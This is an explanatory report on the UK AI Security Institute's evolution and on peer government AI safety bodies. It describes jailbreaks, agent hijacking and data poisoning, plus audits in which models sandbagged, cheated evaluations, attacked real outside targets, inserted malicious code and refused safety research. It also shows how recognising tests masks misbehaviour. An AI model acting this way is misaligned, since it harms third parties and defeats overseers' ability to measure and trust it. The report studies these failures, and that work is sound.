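By early 2024 the AI Safety Institute had three research directors, including Geoffrey Irving, who had helped invent debate, an alignment method. It was also advertising for someone to lead its Safeguards Analysis work, so both alignment and safeguards research had at least a foothold within months.

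Most of the published work that year was about testing, though. The AI Security Institute released its first technical results in May 2024, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. They covered leading models' abilities in cyberattacks, chemistry, biology and acting as agents, and how well the models' safeguards held up.

The institute turned next to safety cases, announcing projects in August 2024 to sketch them for models more advanced than any that existed, with a focus on loss of control. In November it published a template for part of a safety case, arguing that a model is safe because it cannot carry out cyberattacks. This is probably the easiest kind of safety case to write, since tests can supply most of the evidence, but that argument fails once a model can carry out the attacks. A developer must then show that the safeguards will hold or that the model will not try to do harm,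 and showing the latter is an alignment problem.

That month, in *Our First Year*, the institute's director Ilott and chief technology officer Leung described research mainly as something they wanted others to do more of. They planned to encourage it with grants, a bounty for new tests and free software. They named resistance to human control as a risk to measure but did not mention alignment research.

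### The rename and the turn to solutions

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. He gave it a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office. He said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, according to *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", but that was not quite right, because in 2023 DSIT had put biased outputs and discrimination on its list of things to evaluate.

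After its renaming, the institute was still concerned with the risk that motivates alignment research. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, which he mentioned alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

The bigger change came less than four weeks later, on 11 March, when the AI Security Institute said that it had spent the past year building evaluations and would now scale up its work to "conduct and fund technical research" that reduced the risks. It was hiring for three teams, on safeguards, control and alignment, and had recently opened a fund offering academics and non-profits up to £200,000 each. On 6 May it published the teams' research agenda.

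The agenda divided the institute's teams into two groups. The first was eight teams that studied risks. Six each covered one subject: cyberattacks, chemical and biological science that criminals could misuse, other crime, AI systems that act on their own, AI's effects on society, and the manipulation of people. Of the other two, the Science of Evaluations team checked the methods and statistics behind the tests, and the Capabilities Post-Training team worked on getting the best performance out of a model.

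For example, the risk team for criminal misuse wrote requests for help with crimes such as embezzlement and reworded them many times to enlarge the set. It put the requests to several models and had another model grade each reply as a refusal, an insubstantial answer or a substantial one. Many substantial answers meant the developer had not trained the model well enough to refuse, and the team told developers where the gaps were. AISI acknowledges that the test used only text and single exchanges, and measured whether a model would help rather than whether its help would work.

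The other group contained the three "Solutions" teams. Safeguards Analysis attacks protections against misuse, writes guidance on how to test them, and looks for better ones. The Control team studies how to control models that nobody can fully trust. The Alignment team looks for ways to stop models from attempting harm. Irving leads its research, according to a job advertisement (AI Security Institute, 2025). The team includes theorists in fields such as game theory and computational complexity, and researchers who run experiments on real models.

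### What the alignment team has worked out

The alignment team's early work was largely theoretical. One example is its work on human error in debate, a method in which two models narrow a question until a person can judge it. If people's mistakes are random, asking several people mostly cancels them out, but this does not help when everyone makes the same mistake.

In a reply to a reader of the team's agenda, a member of the AI Security Institute team proposed a way around this. The researchers don't know which questions people get wrong, but they assume that these make up some fraction ε of the total. They then change the debate so that it detects whether mistakes on the worst possible set of questions of that size could flip the final answer. If they could, the debate outputs "uncertain".

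In the simplest case, a procedure asks people N questions and combines their answers, h₁ to h_N, into a conclusion f(h₁, …, h_N). The conclusion stands only if changing any εN or fewer of the answers would not alter it.

Suppose that N is 1,000, ε is 1%, and f takes the majority. A vote of 700 to 300 stands because ten changes cannot reverse it, but a vote of 504 to 496 does not, because five changes can. Now suppose instead that the 1,000 answers are steps in a chain of reasoning, and that one wrong step is enough to overturn the conclusion. The debate would then have to report uncertainty even if every step was correct.

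According to the reply, the method still needs a big assumption about people, although a weaker one than that their errors are unbiased. In the simple case above, for example, somebody has to assume a limit on how often people are wrong.

The chain is also unstable, meaning that a small change to its input can drastically change the result. The team is optimistic about solving the obfuscated arguments problem, but its solutions may work only under strict assumptions about stability. The AI Security Institute has said it may be unable to prove that its algorithms are stable, and has invited outside researchers to run experiments in which they make small changes and observe the results.

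This work has made the problems much more precise, but it is still far from a method that a developer could use. The institute's blog had not announced any experiment on debate by late October 2026, though staff also publish elsewhere. Most of the alignment work reported on the blog is either tests for misaligned behavior or grants to outsiders, mainly through the Alignment Project.

### What the safeguards team has found

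Safeguards research has produced more work that people can already use. The safeguards team, one of the institute's Solutions teams, published AgentHarm, its collection of harmful tasks, at a machine-learning conference in 2025. Staff found that they could easily adapt general-purpose "jailbreaks", tricks for getting round a model's safety rules, to work on agents. Jailbroken agents also kept their skills and could carry out harmful tasks with several steps. The research directly improved the institute's testing, which now uses AgentHarm and some unpublished tasks to check new models before release.

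The institute also tests how long a model's protections hold out by timing how long its staff need to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on a model in general rather than on one request. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated that this time had risen from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, an increase of about 40-fold.

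That is a large improvement, and the institute probably deserves some of the credit. Its director wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) that joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse had exposed dozens of weaknesses. But the companies were also improving their protections on their own, so we can't tell from the 40-fold figure how much of the improvement was due to the institute. Staff could also still get round the protections of every system they tested. A few extra hours may deter a casual user but not a determined one. In February 2026 the institute published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

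Some of the team's research concerns cases where the usual protections are of little use, such as open-weight models, which anyone can run without a company's filters. One alternative is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. In October 2026 the institute reported a test of this method on open-weight models of proteins. The filtering was effective and selective, but users might be able to undo it by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on their own data. Relying on filtering alone would therefore be risky for a developer, which is useful for a government to know before it recommends the method.

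The institute also worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, to study data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in a model's training data. They concluded that such attacks may be easier than researchers had believed. Beaumont called the study the largest yet of one form of the attack. The study needed the cooperation of a company that trains models, and its warning applied to every other developer.

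### Staff and money

The institute recruited 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024 and had more than 30 by May 2024. It now counts more than 100 technical staff. The New York Times put the whole workforce at roughly 100 in May 2026, so one of these figures is probably out of date or loosely defined. Staff other than senior leaders earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down much higher pay from AI companies.

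In the founding paper, the government promised to continue the 2024–25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. By May 2026 the government had backed the institute with £360 million. The institute's annual budget is about £66 million.

In October 2026 the British government added £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That equals nearly two years of spending at the current rate, though the period it covers is unclear. It is probably part of the £500 million for AI testing and cyber defence that 10 Downing Street cited a month later. The government said the £120 million was needed to protect infrastructure, public services and businesses from cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats. That justification fits safeguards research much better than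 it fits alignment research such as proofs about debate.

The institute does not appear to have published how it divides its money or staff between testing and research. Counting teams does not reveal the split, because the Solutions teams also run tests and the risk teams also work on remedies. For example, the cyber team has built sets of harmful and harmless requests to help developers decide what a model should refuse.

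### Whether testing shrank

The institute appears to have kept testing models at about the same rate while it scaled up alignment and safeguards research. Ilott and Leung counted 16 models tested in its first year, and Beaumont put the total at more than 30 in December 2025. If they counted in the same way, the institute tested at least 15 more in the 13 months after its first year.

There is no comparable total for 2026, but the institute reported on individual new models more often. At the end of 2024 it published separate blog posts on its tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both done with the US institute. In 2025 it published one, on three Claude models. In the first ten months of 2026 it posted on Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra. Published posts are a crude measure because the institute keeps some results private, but they show no sign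 of a decline.

Testing each model also took more work in 2026 than in 2024. Many of the early tests asked a model hundreds of questions and scored the answers automatically, whereas in 2026 staff were running simulated attacks that took hours. The institute also found that a model's measured ability rises when testers let it use more computing power, which makes thorough tests more expensive.

Lack of access to a model interrupted testing in 2026, and more testers would not have helped. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to LBC. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release only the week before.

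A critic could still argue that the tests themselves needed more attention. In April 2026 staff put an AI agent in a sealed test environment to see what it could find out. Despite their precautions, it identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. In July the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. In August, agents running on Mythos 5 attacked outside targets during a routine test. On 1 October the institute described the security changes it had made since and the work that remained.

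These failings are serious because the institute's main product is reliable tests. But there is no published evidence that alignment research caused them by taking staff away, and stopping that research would not necessarily have produced more security engineers. The institute also needed people who could study a model's behavior, as well as score it, to find out why the agents attacked. It published that investigation in October.

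The growth in staff makes it hard to say how much testing the institute gave up to do alignment and safeguards research. If, for illustration, a third of the 100 technical staff now worked on the three Solutions teams, the remaining 67 or so would still be about twice the size of the entire research team of May 2024. The record shows that testing did not shrink, but the institute might have tested more models, or tested them more safely, if it had put all its new staff into testing.

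### Whether this was mission creep

DSIT made safety research a core function of the institute in November 2023 and gave the limits of evaluation as a reason, so this research is not literally mission creep. The plan explicitly included safeguards research. It did not list alignment research among its examples, but alignment research fits the category of new approaches to safer AI.

The institute's work shifted from a first year dominated by tests to an agenda with three teams devoted to solutions, and its description of itself changed too. Its mission in 2023 was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. A critic could say that theories of how to train honest models have little to do with surprise. The AI Security Institute now says that its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks, and that it also develops and tests mitigations. The AI minister, Narayan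 (2026), described its work more narrowly in *Artificial Intelligence*, his March 2026 answer to a parliamentary question about the institute. He spoke of understanding and evaluating risks and of advancing the science of AI safety, but not of developing remedies.

The test for choosing research has also changed. In 2023 DSIT wanted the institute to do research that universities and companies could not do or were not doing. The 2025 agenda gives weight to solutions that a government-backed organisation is best placed to deliver. Some projects meet only one of these tests. Theoretical work on debate may be neglected, for example, but a university could do it just as well as a government institute. Companies already attack their own safeguards, so that work is hardly neglected, but an independent attacker with access to secret information about weapons can do something they cannot. Someone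 who thinks the institute has drifted could reasonably ask it to explain which test it applies to each project.

Ministers made most of the formal decisions. Sunak's government set the institute's functions, and Kyle narrowed them and changed its name. Andy Burnham moved it into the Cabinet Office in July 2026 when he broke up DSIT, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The institute announced its shift towards solutions in March 2025. It had general permission for this, because DSIT had said in 2023 that the institute would adjust its activities within its headline mission. Ministers may well have approved the change beforehand, but they seem to have made no public decision about it.

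Parliament had little part in these decisions. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung expected the government to put the institute on a statutory footing, which could have given Parliament a chance to define its purpose. Two years later the institute was still part of a government department. Parliament's small role is a fair complaint about accountability, but it applies equally to the choices to test models and to study alignment.

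The charge fits some of the institute's other work better. In February 2026 it published a pilot study of how much AI raises workers' productivity on common tasks, done alongside the government's new Future of Work Unit. The study may be useful, but it is much further from the founding paper's idea of safety research than anything the alignment team does.

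## What other governments chose, 2023 to 2026

Britain's mix of testing, grants and in-house alignment research is unusual. The United States planned something similar in 2024, then narrowed its institute's work to measurement and security. Canada and Australia help fund alignment research, and most other governments have concentrated on testing or on broader research into trustworthy AI.

### The United States

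The American institute published its first strategy in May 2024. According to NIST, its parent agency, the strategy rested on two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. A month later the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, presented its plans to a committee that advises NIST. Her slides, which appear in Tabassi's *AI Innovation Lab* (2024), divide the work into testing, guidance and research. The research plans were to "conduct fundamental technical research on topics such as model interpretability", develop new ways to reduce risks, and encourage independent researchers.

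Interpretability means working out what happens inside a model. Many alignment researchers depend on it, because a model's internal activations might reveal aims that its answers conceal. Kelly's slides did not mention alignment research by name, but the plan to develop "new and improved risk mitigations" was broad enough to include it. The institute had only about a dozen staff at the time, so the slides are better evidence of its hopes than of the work it did.

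In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary in the new Trump administration, re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it new tasks, which SSTI, an American non-profit that follows science policy, reported at the time. The current list, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, opens with nearly the same tasks as the 2025 list, with "SI" in place of "AI". The new name probably comes from President Trump's order to rename AI "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) reports that NASA officials were hurrying to obey that order.

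The centre now has six tasks:

- helping to develop security guidelines and voluntary standards;
- making voluntary agreements with developers and testing their models for risks to national security;
- comparing American systems with those of adversaries;
- looking for backdoors and other hidden behavior in adversaries' systems;
- coordinating evaluations with other agencies;
- representing American interests abroad, partly by opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

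The list no longer includes interpretability or new mitigations. The centre is still supposed to facilitate "collaborative research" with industry, but that research is meant to be on harnessing and securing commercial systems.

In practice the centre's staff do a good deal of research, most of it about measurement. Slides that NIST (2026) presented in March describe a study of agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as an email. Staff built a copy of an office software suite and filled it with thousands of realistic files. They also built a system that finds attacks by evolutionary search, which generally means keeping the attacks that work best, altering them and trying again. They can then measure a model's security by how much searching it takes to break it. This is more informative than testing a fixed list of attacks, because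 real attackers adapt.

Agreements with frontier developers let the centre test models before and after release, and waive the companies' terms of service so that its staff can try to break the models' protections. The staff share results confidentially to help developers improve their safeguards, and have also published research on how agents cheat in evaluations. This resembles the work of the UK institute's testing and safeguards teams, and none of it involves training models to have better aims. In the slides, "alignment" applied to models means how closely Chinese models follow the Chinese Communist Party's talking points.

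The American government still supports interpretability research. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a programme on interpretability, AI control and resistance to attack, with the centre as a partner. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2026 that the centre would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the plan. Only $3.5 million of that, about 4%, was for bringing expertise into government, which included collaborating with outside researchers in these fields, hiring experts and running hackathons. IFP thought the centre would be too small to work with DARPA at all on $26 million a year, and the centre's actual budget was about $15 million.

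Testing has moved closer to the intelligence agencies. In June 2026 Trump ordered NIST and other agencies to set up a classified process for measuring frontier models, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, would decide which models were advanced enough to count as frontier models. By May 2026, a task force that the centre leads on national-security testing had grown to include more than ten agencies, NIST reported.

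### The bills in Congress

Two bills introduced in 2026 would give the centre a basis in law. One is the U.S. House's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in June with four colleagues from both parties. The House science committee replaced its text a few days later and then voted 29 to 0 to send the bill to the full House, according to the committee.

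The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) mentions interpretability once, in a passage about standards. The centre would help NIST's laboratories develop standards, guidelines and best practices, and encourage companies to adopt them voluntarily. These would cover, among other subjects, "measuring and improving the security and reliability" of AI systems, in areas such as robustness and interpretability. "Improving" therefore describes what the standards should help companies do. The centre could help NIST write guidance on using interpretability tools to find faults in a model, but the passage doesn't authorise the centre to invent such tools or to pay universities to invent them.

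A separate duty gives more support to safeguards research. The centre's director would have to "evaluate and improve security measures" and try to reduce the risk of misuse. The listed threats include jailbreaks, model tampering and hidden instructions. The duty covers work on better protections against attackers, but not work on models that cause harm when nobody is attacking or misusing them.

H.R. 9363 would not forbid the centre from doing alignment research, but the passage that comes closest to the subject authorises only support for standards. A director who wanted to do alignment research would have to rely on the bill's vaguest provision, a power to take any other action necessary for the centre's main activities. One of those activities is supporting American leadership in AI "research, development, and evaluation", and on a generous reading the director could argue that alignment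 research contributes to this. The research programme that the bill does describe is "measurement research", which is meant to understand and benchmark what AI systems can do. The bill authorises only $20 million a year for all of the centre's work.

In 2024 the same committee approved a bill for a centre to support American leadership in research on the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*. The official purpose of the 2026 bill omits those words and refers to AI systems in general. The committee passed at least two further amendments to the 2026 text, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*, so the version sent to the House may differ in places from the substitute.

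The other bill, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952), would give the centre the mission of helping companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems. Its staff would build up "blue-teaming", which the bill defines as looking for weaknesses in a system and giving its owner techniques to reduce them. They would also work with industry on reliability and examine safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development. The bill's list of the centre's functions does not mention alignment or interpretability.

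The Senate bill also provides for research, but mainly on testing. It would create a joint programme of test facilities, run by NIST and the Department of Energy, to look for ways to run evaluations with less computing power. That would help with the long, expensive tests the UK institute has been running. Like H.R. 9363, the bill would give the centre no new enforcement powers.

### Canada and other institutes

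Canada's institute is known as CAISI, as the American centre was until autumn 2026, but it has taken a different approach. The Canadian industry department set it up in November 2024, and CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, runs an external research programme for it. In February 2026 CIFAR awarded grants to four researchers as part of the UK institute's Alignment Project. Two of them work at Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, which describes their projects (Amii, 2026).

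Linglong Kong will study models that learn to cheat or drift from their original goal after release, and will test whether correcting them statistically as they run can prevent this. Bei Jiang will look for better ways to estimate rare failures, using statistical methods from other fields that deal with rare events. The UK institute's plan for debate has a similar problem with rare errors. Each project gets $165,000 for its first year and some specialised computing resources, so Canada can support alignment research without building a laboratory for it.

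Singapore made an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute in May 2024. The centre works on safe model design as well as testing, so it may come closer than most to the British mix. But much of safe design has little to do with whether an advanced model would deceive its users. South Korea also housed its institute in a research organisation, the state electronics and telecommunications laboratory ETRI. The institute opened in November 2024 and has separate groups for policy, evaluation and research.

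Japan's institute, part of the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency, ruled out research and development. This is the clearest case of a government deciding against research, though the decision dates from the institute's first year.

France and India spread the work over several bodies. In early 2025 France linked its cybersecurity agency, its national computer science institute, its measurement laboratory and a unit of digital regulation experts, without creating a new legal body. The computer scientists can do research that the measurement laboratory cannot, so it makes little sense to ask whether the French institute does research in house. India announced in January 2025 that its institute would work through universities and other partners. Australia announced an institute in November 2025 that plans to test new models and share information about risks, and Australia also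 contributes to the UK's Alignment Project.

Chinese universities, laboratories and state think tanks formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in early 2025. It presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to government AI safety institutes. Its members do safety research and testing under their own names, so it is hard to say how much the association does itself. China's government could support a lot of alignment research through these members without giving the association a research budget.

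The EU's AI Office, the regulator among these bodies, sits within the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission can fine developers, demand their documents and evaluate their models. An institute without these powers can publish a bad result but must rely on others to act on it. The office's findings, by contrast, may have to survive a legal challenge, which gives it a strong reason to invest in reliable tests first.

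The table compares the institutes that have a single host. "Unclear" means that an institute's stated purpose does not settle the question.

| Institute | Host body | Tests models | Funds alignment research | Does it in house | Regulatory powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Cabinet Office since July 2026; DSIT before that | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| US | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Yes | Not among its tasks | Not among its tasks; studies testing and security | No |
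| Canada | Industry department, with CIFAR running outside research | Yes, jointly with other countries | Yes, through CIFAR | Unclear | No |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | Yes | Unclear | Researches safe model design | No |
| South Korea | ETRI, a state laboratory | Yes | Unclear | Has a safety research group; alignment unclear | No |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Yes, mainly with partners' methods | No, as of 2024 | No, as of 2024 | No |
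| Australia | Industry department | Part of its purpose | Yes, through the UK's fund | Unclear | No |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Yes, and can compel access | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |

### The international network

In her 2024 slides, Kelly said the members of a planned "International AI Safety Network" would aim to exchange information and research, share guidance on testing and reducing risks, and make their evaluations consistent. The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In 2025 several of them, including Singapore, Japan, Canada and South Korea, tested AI agents together.

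By early 2026 the group had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, the name NIST used when it announced the network's list of good practices and open questions in measurement. The new name drops "safety" and puts measurement and evaluation first, although "science" could cover almost any research. NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of more than 280 companies, universities and other organisations. It gave the renamed NIST AI Consortium six task groups on measurement and evaluation and a focus on innovation and adoption.

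The network's new name probably makes little difference to alignment research, because governments that want to cooperate on it do so mainly through the Alignment Project. Canada belongs to both the network and the Alignment Project. The network may have chosen a narrower name partly because governments that disagree about alignment research can still work together on tests, though this is an inference.

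### Why governments chose differently

The institutes' documents mostly record what each government chose and seldom explain why, so most explanations of the pattern are inferences.

An institute's host body seems to affect whether it does research. NIST's stated mission is to promote innovation and competitiveness by advancing "measurement science, standards, and technology", and an institute inside it will tend to hire and reward people who are good at those things. Singapore and South Korea placed their institutes inside research organisations, and both do research. But a government that wants research may choose a research organisation as host for that reason. Kelly also planned interpretability research inside NIST, so the host cannot explain why that research later disappeared from the American list.

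Politics explains that change better. Between Kelly's presentation and Lutnick's new list, the institute stayed at NIST and remained small, and American companies still led the industry. The main change was the administration. Lutnick's decision is on record, but we can only infer whether he objected to this kind of research or simply cared more about security and competition with China. Dropping the word "safety" is weak evidence on its own that a government is turning away from alignment research, since Britain also dropped it in February 2025, and its institute was hiring for an alignment team by the following month.

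An institute's budget limits what it can do itself. IFP calculated that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the British institute's share of total government spending. A centre with $15 million would struggle to both test frontier models and run an alignment laboratory. A small budget is a weaker explanation for not giving grants, because the Canadian awards were small.

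Having frontier developers at home may make a government less interested in doing alignment research, because the companies already do some of it and the government can concentrate on checking and protecting their products. That would fit the United States. Britain has no frontier developer of its own, and its ministers may see research as a way to gain some influence over a technology made elsewhere. Both explanations are speculative, and Japan, which also lacks a leading frontier developer, chose not to do research.

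A mandate is also an imperfect guide to what an institute will do later. Safety research was already one of the UK institute's core functions, so it could build an alignment team that its founding paper never mentioned. The only comparable phrase in the American centre's current list is "collaborative research", which would give a director much weaker grounds for doing the same.

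## Where evaluation ends and alignment research begins

A government that wants its institute to test models and leave alignment research to others has to be able to tell the two apart. A simulated cyberattack is clearly an evaluation and a proof about debate is clearly alignment research, but other cases are harder to classify, and most of these are tests of whether a model will misbehave.

### Three kinds of work

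To measure a dangerous capability, such as breaking into a network, testers need a realistic task, people who know the subject well enough to design and mark it, computing power, and permission to send the model requests, ideally with its safeguards switched off. They also need the model to perform as well as it can. At AISI, teams of cyber and AI specialists push a model further than automatic tests do. Its Capabilities Post-Training team also gives some models, including developers' models, more training before testing them, so testers already change models in order to measure them.

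To test a model for misaligned behaviour, testers have to build a situation that the model finds believable and that gives it an opportunity to misbehave. They usually want to read the model's reasoning text to learn why it acted as it did. They may also change one fact at a time and rerun the test to see what the behaviour depends on.

Changing a model so that it behaves better requires training it, which takes training data, a lot of computing power, and either the model's weights or a training service from the developer. Alignment researchers also need tests for misaligned behaviour to tell whether the change worked. It is less clear whether the people who test models need alignment research.

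### When a model does not try

Capability tests assume that the model is trying to do well. A model that underperforms on purpose, which is called sandbagging, would look safer than it is and might be released with weaker protections than it needs. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes an exercise the UK institute ran with Anthropic and the research non-profit FAR.AI to learn whether testers would notice sandbagging.

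A "red team" of three or four people produced five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the organisers confirm the ability was still there. The other three performed normally but had odd, harmless habits that might look suspicious. A "blue team" of similar size, which did not know how the red team had made the models, had to decide which were holding back.

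The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, reword the prompts and examine the models' internal activations. It classified one of the five models correctly: it caught one of the two underperforming models, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three honest ones. It then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have got two or three right on average. In an earlier 40-hour trial with simpler models, reading answers and rewording prompts had mostly worked.

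Training was still the most useful tool. After training on a single correct answer to a test question, both underperforming models showed their full ability. But the same training sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. This may not matter to a tester who only wants to know what the model can do, since the higher score is the one to record, but it does not tell them whether the model was deceiving them.

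One blue team and a handful of models are too few to establish a detection rate. The red team also trained its models directly to underperform, which is closer to what a dishonest developer might do than to sandbagging that arises by accident in training. Taylor and colleagues think that models which reason about their own strategy could be easier to catch, or harder if they adapt. The exercise is relevant to where evaluation ends because answering a question about capability required the testers to look inside the models and train them.

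### Audits of behaviour

Testers looking for misaligned behaviour must also consider whether the model believes the scenario is real. The UK institute's audit of GPT-5 and three Claude models, which looked for sabotage of safety research, shows how much work it takes to make a test convincing. Another AI system plays the user and invents the results of every command the tested model runs. Each scenario specifies a research goal, a method, whether the research would alter the tested model or a different one, and whether the tested model works alone.

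An AI grader flagged a small number of runs as sabotage. Staff read some of them and judged all of those to be false alarms, so Souly and colleagues reported no confirmed sabotage. But they found that two of the Claude models often refused to help with safety research, for example when it would reduce a model's autonomy.

The simulator builds on Petri, a free tool from Anthropic. According to the AI Security Institute, models consider whether they are being tested far less often in its version than in the original. To check how realistic the simulator was, staff took records of their own everyday work with Claude Code, a coding assistant, and ran the same tasks through it, so that any difference the models noticed would come from the simulated environment and not from the task. When asked which record was the test, most models did no better than guessing, and the best was right 62% of the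 time.

Models could still tell the sabotage scenarios from ordinary work, because the tasks were more sensitive than anything the staff normally asked for. Souly and colleagues think this may be partly unavoidable, since many of the dangers they test for arise only in situations that are rare in real use.

Later audits found many instances of misbehaviour. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, put OpenAI's models into 100 simulated hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed and the internet seemed to be available. They counted how often a model tried to slip malicious code into software belonging to people outside the exercise. GPT-6 Astra tried in 29% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6%. GPT-5.5, which faced fewer scenarios, never did. In the ten scenarios that most often produced the behaviour, adding one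 sentence saying that anything not listed was out of scope cut GPT-6 Astra's attempts from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

An institute can do all of this without knowing how the model was trained, and few people would object to calling it evaluation. The work becomes harder to classify when staff try to explain the result, as they did after Mythos 5 attacked an outside target.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting experiment, in which staff added up to 16 clarifications to the model's summary of its work. Each indicated that the target, the maintainer of a software project, was a real outsider. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that the attack was harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When staff also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked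 in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models tested also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person. This result depends partly on how the question was worded. When staff asked instead whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers often keep such files. Staff listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which supported the conclusion that allowed the model to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training which rewards finishing a task may favour models that reason their way to convenient conclusions. They had too little information about the training to test this, and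 they recommend that researchers who have that information investigate further.

The institute's staff began with a question any responsible tester would ask after such an incident, and they ended with a hypothesis about how training shapes a model's reasoning. That hypothesis is part of alignment research, whatever the team is called.

### What a clean result proves

The same investigation ran eight models through the 100 scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 look much safer, but they were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to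 better alignment.

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested evaluation awareness, and some arithmetic shows how much it matters. Suppose that a model misbehaves at rate *p* in real use, but always behaves well when it recognises a test, which happens with probability *r*. Testers will then see it misbehave at a rate of

*p*(1 − *r*).

If *p* is 10% and *r* is 80%, they see misbehaviour in 2% of runs on average. In 100 independent runs, they would have about a 13% chance of seeing none.

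Testers usually have to reason in the other direction, from what they saw to the true rate. If 100 runs produce no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that the rate of observable failures is below about 3%, because a higher rate would probably have produced at least one. They must then divide by 1 − *r* to get a limit on the true rate, which is about 15% when *r* is 80%.

| Chance that the model recognises the test (*r*) | Rate testers see if the true rate is 10% | Chance of no failures in 100 runs if the true rate is 10% | Upper limit on the true rate after no failures in 100 runs |
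|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | less than 0.01% | 3% |
| 50% | 5% | 0.6% | 6% |
| 80% | 2% | 13% | 15% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 61% | 59% |

More runs can make up for the tests a model recognises, but testers need to know *r*, the share it recognises, to work out how many. With *r* at 80%, five times as many runs would bring the upper limit on the misbehaviour rate back down to 3%. Opus 5.5 didn't misbehave in 300 runs, which would put its misbehaviour rate in tests below about 1% if the runs were independent. Its true rate could be as high as 5% if it recognised four tests in five, or 20% if it recognised 19 in 20. Nothing suggests that Opus 5.5 misbehaves that often, but the test alone can't rule it out.

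The formula leaves out the opposite error. A model may treat its surroundings as fake and its actions as harmless, and so behave worse than it would in real use. If it misbehaves at rate *q* in those cases, testers see *p*(1 − *r*) + *qr*. With *p* at 10%, *r* at 80% and *q* at 30%, they would see 26% and overestimate the danger. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were made up, so its 32% may be too high as a guide to real use.

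Testers can't simply discard such results. Mythos 5 called a real person simulated and attacked them. OpenAI has also reported that a model reasons that it is in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic from real use. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real.

### Estimating how often a model recognises a test

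The simplest way to estimate *r* is to count how often a model mentions that it may be in a test. In the institute's audit, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17% of cases when allowed to reason first, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36%. GPT-5 never did, but the staff could not read its reasoning text, so this is weak evidence that it did not consider the possibility.

A model may also recognise a test and not mention it. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less often than its predecessor but could still often tell tests from real use. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes this finding in *Claude Opus 4.6*, expects later models to get better at spotting tests and to mention them less. If he is right, the easiest measure of *r* will improve while the problem gets worse.

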